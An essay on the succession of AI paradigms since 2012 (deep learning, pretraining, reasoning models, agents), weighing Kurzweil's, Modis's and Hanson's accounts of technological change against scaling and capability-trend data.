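AI has gone through several paradigms since 2012. In deep learning, a network with many layers learns from examples instead of following rules that people write. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, made errors on 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most of the field had given up on neural networks years before. A small group of researchers had kept going because they believed in the method, partly with money from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, so the next paradigm was ready when graphics processors became powerful enough to run it. This fits Kurzweil's account of the transistor, except that hardly anyone felt pressure from the exhaustion of the old methods.

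Deep learning at first relied on people to label examples, which limited how much data it could use. Large-scale pretraining removed that limit by training models to predict the next word, which is already there in the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's prediction error falls predictably but slowly as developers add computing power. Ten times as much computing power reduces the error by only about 11%. Companies could improve their models reliably, but each improvement cost more, and the supply of good text was finite. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the winners of the 2012 ImageNet competition, said that pretraining as researchers knew it would end because there is only one internet.

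By then the replacement was already in use. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. It solved 74% of the problems in a competition for the best American high-school mathematicians, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Developers then used similar training to make agents that carry out long tasks with tools.

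Reasoning training soon approached a limit of its own. In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), Josh You of the research group Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI had used ten times as much computing power for o3's reasoning training as for o1's about four months earlier. Growth that fast was possible because reasoning training was still a small part of total training compute. If it used 1% of a company's training compute and grew tenfold every four months while the total grew fourfold a year, it would take up the whole budget in about ten months and could then grow no faster than the budget. Josh You therefore expected the growth of reasoning training to slow, perhaps within a year, unless researchers found other ways to improve it.

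### One trend or several curves

Measured by results, the sequence looks surprisingly smooth. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR estimated the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. From 2019 to early 2025, through pretraining and into the first reasoning models, that length fits a single exponential trend fairly well, doubling about every seven months. It may have grown faster from 2024.

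AI progress seems to have sped up twice since early 2024. Epoch AI reported in late 2025 that the best scores on its capabilities index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and noted that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests a further acceleration after October 2025, when agents were taking over more of the research, though the acceleration was weaker across all developers. Two accelerations within three years would fit Kurzweil's expectation of continual acceleration, and would also fit Hanson's account if they were the start of a new mode, but so far they don't fit Modis's lulls.

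Hanson's distinction between modes that replace each other and modes that complement each other may explain why AI's transitions have been so smooth. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and companies that had invested in tubes lost much of their advantage. Reasoning models build on pretraining instead of replacing it. Developers make them by training a pretrained model further, so a better pretrained model makes a better reasoner, and a better reasoner makes a better agent. If a new paradigm made pretrained language models useless, as farming replaced hunting, the change could be much more abrupt.

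In November 2025 Sutskever described such a sequence in his own field. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, this time with big computers. His reason was close to Kurzweil's. He said companies preferred scaling while it worked because it was a safe way to invest, but had to look for new ideas once making everything larger no longer promised enough.

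We can't tell from the lengths of AI's paradigms whether Kurzweil's rule or Modis's is right, because there have been so few paradigms and there is no agreed way to count them. By one count, large-scale pretraining came eight years after deep learning, reasoning models four years after that, and agents within about another year. Under Kurzweil's rule, these shrinking intervals would be an acceleration, but under Modis's they could mean that a ceiling is near. Someone who counted the transformer of 2017, the network design behind today's language models, as a separate paradigm would get different intervals.

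A more pressing question is what AI agents can contribute to the next shift, because companies are handing them much of the research. Most of the agents that did well in the experiments described earlier could use a score to check whether a change helped, which suits work within a paradigm. If companies gave their agents only this kind of work, research could run at full speed to the end of the current curve and stall there, even if every agent were fully motivated to raise its score.

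Someone would have to reserve chips for ideas that look worse at first. Investors were still willing to fund such work in 2025. Sutskever's own company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion without a product.
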